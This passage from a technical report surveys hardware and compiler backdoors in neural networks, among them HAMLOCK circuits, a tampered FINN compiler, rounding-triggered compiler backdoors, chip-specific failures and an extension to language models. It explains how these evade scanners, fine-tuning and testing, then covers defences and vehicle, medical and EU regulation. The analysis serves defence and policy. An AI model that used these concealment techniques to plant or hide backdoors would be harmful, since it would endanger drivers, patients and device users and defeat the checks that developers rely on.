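|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 0.05% to 0.06% | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| VGG-16 | 0.08% to 0.10% | 1.14% to 3.39% |
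| ResNet-18 | less than 0.01% | up to 0.01% |

These are estimates from chip-design software, because the researchers did not manufacture a chip. They argue that physical tests could not find the circuit, but they did not run any. An extra 3.39% of power would probably be harder to hide than an extra 0.01%.

The circuit can also include a counter or combine several conditions, so it could activate only after a car has driven a certain distance, or only when a particular sign appears in fog. In a small test with two triggers, the attack succeeded every time both were in the picture and never when only one was.

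HAMLOCK works only if the chip maker can change the weights without the customer noticing. This is plausible if the maker delivers the chip with the network already on it and the customer cannot read the weights back. It would be especially easy if the weights were built into the circuits, because the maker would need the network to produce the chip. If the customer instead loads its own signed weights onto the finished chip, this overwrites the altered neurons, and the attack's circuit should have nothing to react to. The paper does not cover general-purpose processors, which most phones and PCs use.

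### A compiler that adds a counter

A compiler translates a trained network into a program or circuit for a particular chip. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) tampered with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns networks into circuits for reconfigurable chips. Their version adds a counter to the circuit for the last layer, without changing the network or its weights. After a set number of inferences, the circuit changes the scores, either for one picture in each cycle or for every picture from then on.

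The attacker does not need to know the network or its training data. In the most damaging setting, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10% on small pictures of objects. FINN can compare the circuit's output with the model's, but this check uses a single picture and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never gets far enough to trigger the attack.

The researchers set the counter to five, so a developer who ran five pictures in a row without a reset would have discovered the attack. A real attacker would choose a higher number. At 30 pictures per second, a counter set to one million would take about nine hours to reach its limit, and one set to a billion would take more than a year. Because nothing in the picture triggers the attack, it suits sabotage better than unlocking one particular phone.

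### An honest compiler and a dishonest model

An attacker can also exploit a compiler that nobody has tampered with. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes a model for others to download. A developer tests the model, finds nothing wrong and compiles it with an official compiler, but the compiled version has a backdoor.

The attack relies on rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every number. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds each sum down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real number formats keep more digits but also round, so the order of additions slightly affects the result. Compilers reorder additions and merge some steps to make the network faster. In the researchers' tests on ordinary networks, these changes altered the scores by less than a millionth and never changed the chosen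 class.

The attacker turns this tiny difference into a backdoor by splitting the network after its first few operations. Suppose the value at the split is 5.0000000 before compilation and 5.0000005 afterwards for a picture with the trigger, but below 5 both times for clean pictures. The attacker subtracts 5 from this value, and the next operation replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is then above zero only when the picture contains the trigger and the network has been compiled. The attacker trains the rest of the network to give the chosen class in that case and the correct class in all others.

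The researchers tested six image networks with three compilers, on a main processor and a graphics processor. The attack succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time after compilation, whereas the trigger did no better than chance before it. On clean pictures, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each network chose the same class at least 99.9% of the time.

The researchers also compiled the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, without altering them. For 31 of the models, they could construct a pattern that usually made the compiled version choose a different class from the original. This is limited evidence of danger, because the researchers started from pictures on which the model was almost undecided between two classes, and the patterns were fairly large. The result does show that a difference between the two versions does not prove tampering.

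An attacker has to prepare the model for a compiler that the developer will use. Success with other compilers varied, though some of the prepared models worked on all of them. On small devices, the number format may limit the attack more. The tests used floating-point numbers, but adding integers gives the same result in any order, so a network that calculates entirely in integers should be much less exposed. Quantisation can still be a risk, however, because Chen and colleagues cite several earlier attacks in which it activates a hidden backdoor.

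### A model that fails on one type of chip

Different chips also add numbers in different orders. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two Nvidia graphics processors add up the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact sum is 1, but one processor gives 0.99999994 and the other 0.99999905.

In this attack, too, the attacker supplies the model. The attacker picks one picture and adjusts the weights until the network is almost undecided about it, then looks for small changes to the model that make the picture's predicted class differ between two types of chip. One method reorders the weights without changing what the network should calculate, and another flips five bits. The attacker tries 256 variants in each round and keeps one that produces different classes on the two chips. The picture needs no trigger, and a developer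 who tests it only on the chip that gives the correct class will not see the error.

On every pair of chips but one, the researchers managed this for at least 94% of the pictures they tried. The exception was a processor paired with a virtual version of itself, which calculated identically on one of the networks. The altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy. Making a network fail on several chosen pictures at once was harder, and with five pictures the attack mostly failed.

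The attack works only if the device receives almost exactly the picture that the attacker prepared. It still worked when the researchers changed the input values by up to about 1,000 of the smallest steps that the number format allows. For a brightness between 0.5 and 1 in the 32-bit format, that is a change of about 0.00006. One brightness level of an ordinary 8-bit camera is about 0.004, roughly 65 times as much. Two photographs of the same stop sign or face always differ by more than that, so a car or a phone seems a poor target. A medical scan is a better target because the hospital stores it as a file and can submit the same file again.

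The tests also covered only large Nvidia processors for data centres and workstations. It is not yet known whether the small chips in edge systems differ from one another in a usable way.

### Why scanning the model finds nothing

A developer who scans a downloaded model runs it on an office computer, but the answer depends on more than the weights. If θ stands for the weights, c for the compiler and h for the chip, the developer examines

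f(x; θ, c₁, h₁)

while the device calculates

f(x; θ, c₂, h₂)

A typical scanner looks for a small pattern that pushes many pictures into one class. The weight-swapping trojan leaves the scanned weights clean. HAMLOCK alters the weights, but the network still classifies pictures with the trigger correctly, so the trigger doesn't cause the shift the scanner looks for. Two scanners, including Neural Cleanse, did not flag a HAMLOCK model in any of the researchers' trials. Four scanners gave the compiler backdoors about the same scores as clean models. The fault attack LATCH also got past several scanners because the scanned model lacked the final step. Möller and colleagues' backdoors have no such pattern for a scanner to find.

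Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model, which may remove a hidden backdoor by accident. A single training step left at most 6% of the chip-specific backdoors working. Fine-tuning also reduced the success rate of three compiler backdoors from almost 100% to between 5% and 24%. HAMLOCK with one neuron still succeeded every time, even when the researchers fine-tuned the network on pictures with the trigger and the correct labels. The network already classified those pictures correctly, so there was no error for the training to correct by changing the neuron.

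### Would anyone do this?

Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents of this kind in deep-learning accelerators. They cite a 2012 report of a backdoor in a military chip, but that case did not involve a neural network. Undetectable trojans would leave no recorded incidents, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

A chip maker also has a lot to lose, because if a customer found a trojan in one product, other customers would have reason to distrust everything the company sells. And someone who wants one car to misread one sign can try a sticker or a projector, which costs far less than corrupting a chip.

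The commercial argument is weaker if the attacker is not the company. A single employee could insert the circuit, and so could a government with influence over a factory. The argument hardly applies to downloaded models, since someone who publishes a free model under an invented name has no business to lose. Attackers may also expect to escape blame, because a trojan that acts once after months of use looks like a random fault.

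A trojan makes the most sense for someone who wants influence over many devices. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put a dormant circuit into every car and load the harmful weights into only a few. They say worries about chip supply have already led governments to act, citing the European Chips Act and the American CHIPS and Science Act.

### Testing the finished device

The wrong answer appears only when the model, the compiled program and the chip are combined, so the obvious response is to test the complete device. This catches crude attacks, such as a counter set to five. It would also reveal a chip-specific backdoor if the test set happened to include the attacker's picture.

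Testing is much less likely to find a backdoor that needs a particular trigger. Amgain and colleagues applied STRIP, the picture-blending test, to networks with the HAMLOCK circuit active. In one traffic-sign test, it flagged 7.72% of the pictures with the trigger and 7.85% of the clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. Long tests are also limited, because a manufacturer can run a device for nine hours before selling it but rarely for a year.

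### Comparing outputs before and after compilation, and across chips

A developer can run the same pictures through the original model and the finished device and look for differences. Warnecke and colleagues say this could detect their trojan but would take many pictures and would not reveal the trigger. Comparing the scores as well as the chosen classes would probably work better. The trojan swaps in its own weights for every picture, so it may change some scores slightly even when the class stays the same. A quantised network calculates mostly in integers, so it is reasonable to expect an exact match. The accelerator would have to make the scores available, though.

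Comparing scores on ordinary pictures would not expose HAMLOCK's circuit, which does not change the scores until the trigger appears. It would not easily expose a compiler backdoor either, because compilers without a backdoor also cause tiny differences in the scores. Existing methods for proving a compiler correct look for logic errors, and Chen and colleagues say these methods cannot yet handle rounding.

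The comparison can continue while the device is in use, when an attacker may show it the trigger. If a car repeats one frame in 100 on a second processor and an altered sign is in view for 20 frames, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one of those frames. Repeating every frame would catch more but would require a second processor as fast as the first. This is easier for a hospital, which may analyse only a few hundred scans a day and can wait a minute for the second result.

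The device can also hinder the trojan without finding it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which weights travel to the accelerator, so that the trojan can no longer locate the ones it is meant to replace.

### Inspecting the chip

To look for a trojan in a finished chip, a laboratory removes the layers one by one, photographs each under an electron microscope and reconstructs the circuit with software. If the laboratory has a trustworthy design to compare it with, any addition should stand out. If the designer or one of its suppliers inserted the trojan, no such design exists, and the inspectors have to recognise a few malicious gates in an unfamiliar circuit. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice. States could afford to inspect a few samples this way, but not large numbers of chips.

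The inspection destroys the chip, so it can cover only a sample. Inspecting one chip is enough if the trojan is in all of them. If a factory altered one chip in 1,000, inspecting 20 would give a 2% chance of finding one.

Checking the design before manufacture is cheaper and leaves the chips intact. Automatic tools can search the design code for suspicious structures, but they can miss a small trojan. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026) extended HAMLOCK to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, with success rates of up to 99.5% when the trigger was in the user's text. Their circuit only compares activations with each other, so none needs to be unusually high. The design-checking tools they tried did not detect it. As with the original HAMLOCK, they did not test whether measurements on a physical chip would.

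Publishing the whole design would let independent experts examine it. But a factory could still produce a different circuit, so Warnecke and colleagues conclude that accelerators for security-critical uses also need a trusted factory.

### Two suppliers and a record of components

A developer could put accelerators from two manufacturers into the same device and compare their answers. The answers would differ when a trojan in one accelerator acted, or when a model failed on only one type of chip. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both products in the same way.

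A second chip needs more money, space and power, and it helps only if the two chips are independent. Both manufacturers may use the same factory, the same compiler or circuit blocks from the same supplier. A backdoor in the model's weights would produce the same wrong answer on both chips. The device also needs a rule for handling disagreements, which ordinary rounding differences will sometimes cause. A phone can ask for the PIN, and a hospital can ask a doctor. A car that gets "stop" from one chip and "right of way" from the other has to decide at once, and choosing the more cautious answer would let an attacker who controls one chip stop the car at will.

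A cheaper defense is to use separate suppliers for separate tasks. HAMLOCK requires an attacker who can change both the weights and the chip, so a customer can make the attack harder by not letting the chip maker handle the final model. This helps less against the weight-swapping trojan, because the person who adds the circuit and the person who later programs it don't need to know much about each other's work.

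Amgain and colleagues call for closer vetting of suppliers and better checks on where models come from. A useful record would list the source and hash of the starting model, the compiler version and the chip's production batch. Like a record of training data, it would help the manufacturer trace the affected cars after a compromised component is discovered, but it would not show that the components are harmless. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the compiler is genuine and the model's hash matches that of the published file, so every entry would be correct despite the attack.

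## Can a read-only model be repaired, and what do regulators require?

If a manufacturer stores a network in mask ROM, it can repair the network only by replacing the chip. To send repairs to devices already in use, it has to store the network in rewritable memory and control who can write to it. The main rules for cars, medical devices and biometric products mostly favour rewritable memory with such controls. They require manufacturers to deal with flaws that appear after the sale, and none requires read-only models or in-house data.

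### Why deployed models have to change

In December 2025, Waymo recalled just over 3,000 driverless cars because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its warning lights on. Nobody had attacked the cars. Waymo updated the software without replacing any parts, but if the fault had been in a network built into a chip, it would have had to replace the chip in every car. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo had begun to change the software, so a manufacturer may need more than one attempt to repair a fault.

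Security creates the same need, because cars often stay on the road for more than ten years and researchers keep publishing new attacks. Robust training against a new attack produces new weights, which are useless to a car that cannot load them. The same problem arises if the developer discovers a backdoor in the model after release.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which exploits a mistake in the first program that an iPhone runs at start-up. The program is in read-only memory, so Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The damage was limited because an attacker had to connect a cable to the phone, and a restart undid the attack.

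However, attackers can also use an update system to deliver malicious software. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, an attacker may forge an update, alter the software before it enters an otherwise sound update process, steal the key that makes updates valid, or block genuine updates. A forged update could reach every car of the same model, whereas replacing a ROM chip changes only one car.

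### How a signed update works

The usual compromise is to make a small part of the device permanent and leave the model rewritable. The permanent part, called the root of trust, is the start-up program and public key on which secure boot also relies. A typical update then has five steps:

1. The manufacturer tests the new weights and calculates their hash. It puts the hash, the version number and the type of device in a short file called a manifest, and signs the manifest with its private key.
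2. The device downloads the manifest and the weights into a spare area of storage while the old model keeps working. It checks the signature, hashes the weights and compares the result with the manifest.
3. The device compares the version number with a counter that holds the oldest version it may accept. If the number is lower, it rejects the update.
4. The device loads the new model and tries it on a few inputs with known answers. If the model fails or the process stops halfway, the device goes back to the old copy.
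5. If the model passes, the device raises the counter and replaces the old copy.

Oesch and colleagues want the manifest to cover the preprocessing, the inference program and the accelerator's configuration as well as the model. Correct weights can still give wrong answers if, for example, the new model expects pictures of a different size.

The counter provides the rollback protection that secure boot needs. Without the counter, an attacker could reinstall version 7 of a sign reader and exploit a flaw that version 8 had repaired. One-time-programmable memory is a good place for the counter because the attacker must not be able to lower it. If each step permanently sets one more bit, 64 bits allow 64 steps, so a manufacturer with many releases may raise the counter only when an old version is dangerous.

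The device should try version 8 before it raises the counter. Otherwise, if version 8 failed, the device would also have to reject version 7 and would have no usable model. If a fault appears weeks after the test, the manufacturer can sign the weights from version 7 again as version 9, provided that the old flaw is less serious than the new one.

Keeping a fallback copy of a 25.6 MB neural network doubles the storage to 51.2 MB, which is little for a car but impossible for a small microcontroller with a few megabytes of flash. Such a device might keep only a simple program that can fetch a new model, and operate without a model until the new one arrives.

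### If an attacker gets the key or the server

Someone who steals the signing key can make every device accept any model. The thief could also give a malicious model a very high version number, so that devices raise their counters and then reject the manufacturer's repair. To recover, the manufacturer needs a second trusted key and a way to cancel the first, both built into the devices before the theft.

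Splitting the authority to sign reduces this risk. Suppose three employees each hold a key, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen. If any one key can sign an update, an attacker has about a 3% chance of being able to sign one. If the device requires two signatures, the chance falls to about 0.03%. The thefts are not independent if all three employees use the same type of computer or work in the same office.

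An attacker who controls only the download server cannot forge a signature but can withhold updates, leaving devices on a version with a known flaw. Uptane, an open design for car updates, addresses this with signed information that expires, so a car can detect when it has stopped receiving current information. Uptane also uses two servers. One holds software signed with keys that stay offline, and the other specifies what each car should install. The car installs an update only if the information from both servers matches.

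None of this helps if the attacker changes the weights before the manufacturer signs them. Oesch and colleagues say that testing the model's behaviour then becomes the main defence. They also want manufacturers to ensure that no device in the field can sign updates for the others.

Cancelling a key or cutting off a captured device keeps future updates from reaching the device, but cannot take back weights an attacker has already extracted. Shutting devices down can also cause harm. Oesch and colleagues warn that interrupting a heart monitor may be as dangerous as an attack, and that an attacker who can set off a tamper alarm could use it to switch off the monitor at a critical moment. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance what a device may still do while nobody can verify it.

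### The position of each rule

The table shows how the main rules apply to read-only models and to training data kept in-house. The last two columns are interpretations, because none of these texts mentions read-only models.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Read-only model | In-house data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, vehicle security | binding where countries apply it | permitted, but hard to maintain | no specific rule |
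| UN Regulation 156, vehicle updates | binding for vehicles that permit updates | permitted | no specific rule |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and ISO/PAS 8800, vehicles | voluntary | permitted | permitted |
| Section 524B, US medical devices | binding for internet-capable devices | works against it | no specific rule |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | permitted | permitted if the data are suitable |
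| EU Cyber Resilience Act | reporting duties apply, most others start in 2027 | works against it | no specific rule |

### Approval of cars

Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. It must first get a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which is how it organises the work of finding and reducing risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then assesses the risks, protects against them and tests the protections.

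The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. UNECE sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the process as an audit that includes interviews. In the European Union, Regulation 155 has applied to new types of mass-produced car since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. The United States does not take part in this system, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

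A read-only model would help a manufacturer meet Regulation 155's requirement to control access to a vehicle's data and code. But the manufacturer must also respond to new threats "within a reasonable timeframe", and its duties continue until no vehicle of that type is in use. It could respond without an update, by replacing a chip or switching off a function, but that could be expensive or make the car less useful. In practice, the regulation therefore favours models that the manufacturer can update.

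The regulation's list of threats includes compromised parts, unauthorised replacement of sensors and interference with sensors, so it covers some of the attacks on chips and camera links. It does not mention stickers on road signs. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, and an authority could reasonably expect that to include stickers, though the regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical and electronic components. The list does not mention training data either, and the closest entries are staff who abuse their access to servers and software altered before an update.

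Manufacturers report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work. If the report is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the management certificate, and the manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals too.

### Approval of updates to cars

UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish text of UN Regulation 156, applies only to vehicles that permit software updates, so a car whose software nobody could change would fall outside it. It defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. A model's weights are digital data, so sending a car a new model counts as a software update even if the program around the model stays the same.

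The manufacturer must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and record every software version with data, such as a hash, that can reveal changes. If an update sent wirelessly fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. Such an update may start only if the car has enough power to finish it or recover from a failure. If updating while driving could be dangerous, the manufacturer must ensure the car can't be driven during the update.

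Neither regulation describes a version counter. Regulation 155 lists an attack that returns a component to old software. The protection it names is checking the authenticity and integrity of messages, but a signature check alone would not stop this attack.

The manufacturer also has to assess whether an update affects a feature that the authority has approved. If it does, the approval may need an extension. This gives manufacturers a reason to update less often, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. A manufacturer can decide not to notify the authority of an update, but the authority periodically checks such decisions and may check only a sample of them.

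Under Regulation 156, as under Regulation 155, the authority issues a management certificate valid for up to three years and tests a vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal for non-mandatory guidance under which manufacturers would show compliance through documents, a presentation and an audit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* reports that the UN's vehicle forum has adopted a revised series of the regulation, with no votes against.

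### Standards for security and for AI in vehicles

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes how to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. It is voluntary, but the Vehicle Certification Agency says it closely matches the requirements of Regulation 155. An engineer might list the sign reader's weights as something to protect, estimate how hard they are to alter and how much harm altering them would do, and then choose a protection such as read-only memory or signed updates. The assessor checks whether the manufacturer followed the process and can justify the result.

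The standard also covers how a manufacturer and its suppliers divide the work. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so they have to pass its requirements on to suppliers by contract. A contract could, for instance, require a labelling firm to record who labelled each picture, or a chip maker to disclose who supplied its circuit blocks.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues before agreeing a full standard. It mainly addresses faults and inadequate outputs rather than attacks, and it complements ISO/SAE 21434. It treats a dataset like any other safety-related part of the system, to be specified, collected, checked and maintained. Manufacturers can use outside or in-house data, but the data must cover the conditions the car will meet. They show compliance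 through a documented safety argument supported by test results.

### US rules for medical devices

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered new applications for "cyber devices" since March 2023. These devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the ability to connect broadly enough to include devices with a suitable port, so a diagnostic device is not exempt just because the hospital keeps it offline.

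The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also make patches available, on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. This duty is hard to meet if the vulnerability is in the weights of a network stored in mask ROM. The manufacturer might be able to patch the surrounding software instead, for example to reject a certain kind of manipulated scan, but that will not work for every flaw.

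Manufacturers must list their software components, including open-source ones. The law does not mention training data or weights. A downloaded model with a backdoor could therefore be missing from the list, or appear there under its correct name with the backdoor undetected.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued in February, explains how to meet these requirements and replaces a version from June 2025. It is not binding, so manufacturers may comply with the law in another way. It covers more devices than the law does, including those that have software or programmable logic but no network connection. Since 2023, the FDA has recommended in this guidance that devices install only cryptographically authenticated updates and use signatures to prevent unauthorised downgrades.

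The FDA mainly judges security from the manufacturer's documents, including a threat analysis and reports of tests in which specialists try to break into the device. The agency does not normally run its own attacks, so its judgment depends on which ones the manufacturer chose to test.

The FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published ten principles for medical machine learning in 2021. One calls for data that represent the intended patients, and another for test data that are independent of the training data. A hospital that trains and tests a network only on its own scans may struggle to follow either principle if other hospitals will use the network.

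### From locked algorithms to change plans

The first AI devices the FDA authorised had what it calls locked algorithms, which give the same result each time they receive the same input and do not learn from the patients they are used on. The term describes only the algorithm's behaviour, so a locked network may still be stored in ordinary rewritable flash, where malware can change it. A manufacturer can also replace one locked network with another through an update.

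Significant changes to a device usually require a new application, which discourages manufacturers from improving a network often. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer of a network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease might plan to extend it from one type of camera to a second. Under the plan, the manufacturer would retrain the network on pictures from both types and release the new version only if it detects at least 87% of disease cases and correctly clears at least 90% of healthy patients. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Extending the network to detect glaucoma is outside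 the plan and needs a separate review.

The plan makes repairs quicker but gives the FDA less chance to catch an attack, because the agency approves the procedure before the new weights exist and doesn't review each set before release. A network with a backdoor could meet both accuracy targets, because a backdoor barely affects results on ordinary pictures. Under the FDA's guidance on such plans, manufacturers also describe how they will collect and manage retraining data. The description could include safeguards against poisoning, such as recording who added each picture.

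### Data and attacks under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only law in the table that deals directly with attacks on neural networks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist unauthorised attempts to change their use, results or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Read-only storage may help a system resist unauthorised changes, but it does not address any of these three attacks. If a system does not meet the requirements, the provider has to correct it, disable it or take it off the market, which would be costly for a model in ROM.

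Article 10 of the Act requires providers to document where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them, and to look for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers may use outside data and may have outside services check the data. Managing data in-house makes their origin easier to document but does not make them representative.

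These requirements do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, which include medical devices.

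Of the three main examples, cars, face locks and diagnosis, Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act will apply directly mainly to diagnosis. A face lock that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be does not count as a high-risk biometric system, unlike one that picks people out of a crowd. Cars remain under vehicle approval law, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules there.

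The independent body that assesses a diagnostic network as a medical device will also check these requirements. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work. Testing will depend heavily on the standards, because Article 15 does not specify how many attacks a system must survive or how strong they must be. A substantial change to a system requires a new assessment, but the Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn if the provider described the changes in advance, which is similar to the American change plans.

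### Biometric products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software sold in the European Union but excludes cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. It fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for face authentication. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

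From then on, manufacturers must be able to address vulnerabilities through security updates, and must normally provide them free of charge for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where appropriate, the updates install automatically unless the user opts out. A face lock with its whole network in mask ROM would have trouble meeting this requirement if someone found an exploitable flaw in the weights. The Act also requires products to protect stored programs and data against unauthorised changes, which supports signing updates and protecting the enrolled template. It does not require manufacturers to keep training data in-house.

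Biometric readers belong to a class of "important" products that require stricter assessment. A manufacturer may assess its own reader only if the reader follows recognised standards or has a suitable European security certificate. Otherwise, an independent body must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system. A phone does not enter this class just because it contains a face reader.

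The Act also requires a way to reset a product to its original state. A read-only factory copy would make this easy, but the factory model may contain a flaw that a later update repaired. A safer reset would erase the owner's template and settings and keep the newest approved model.
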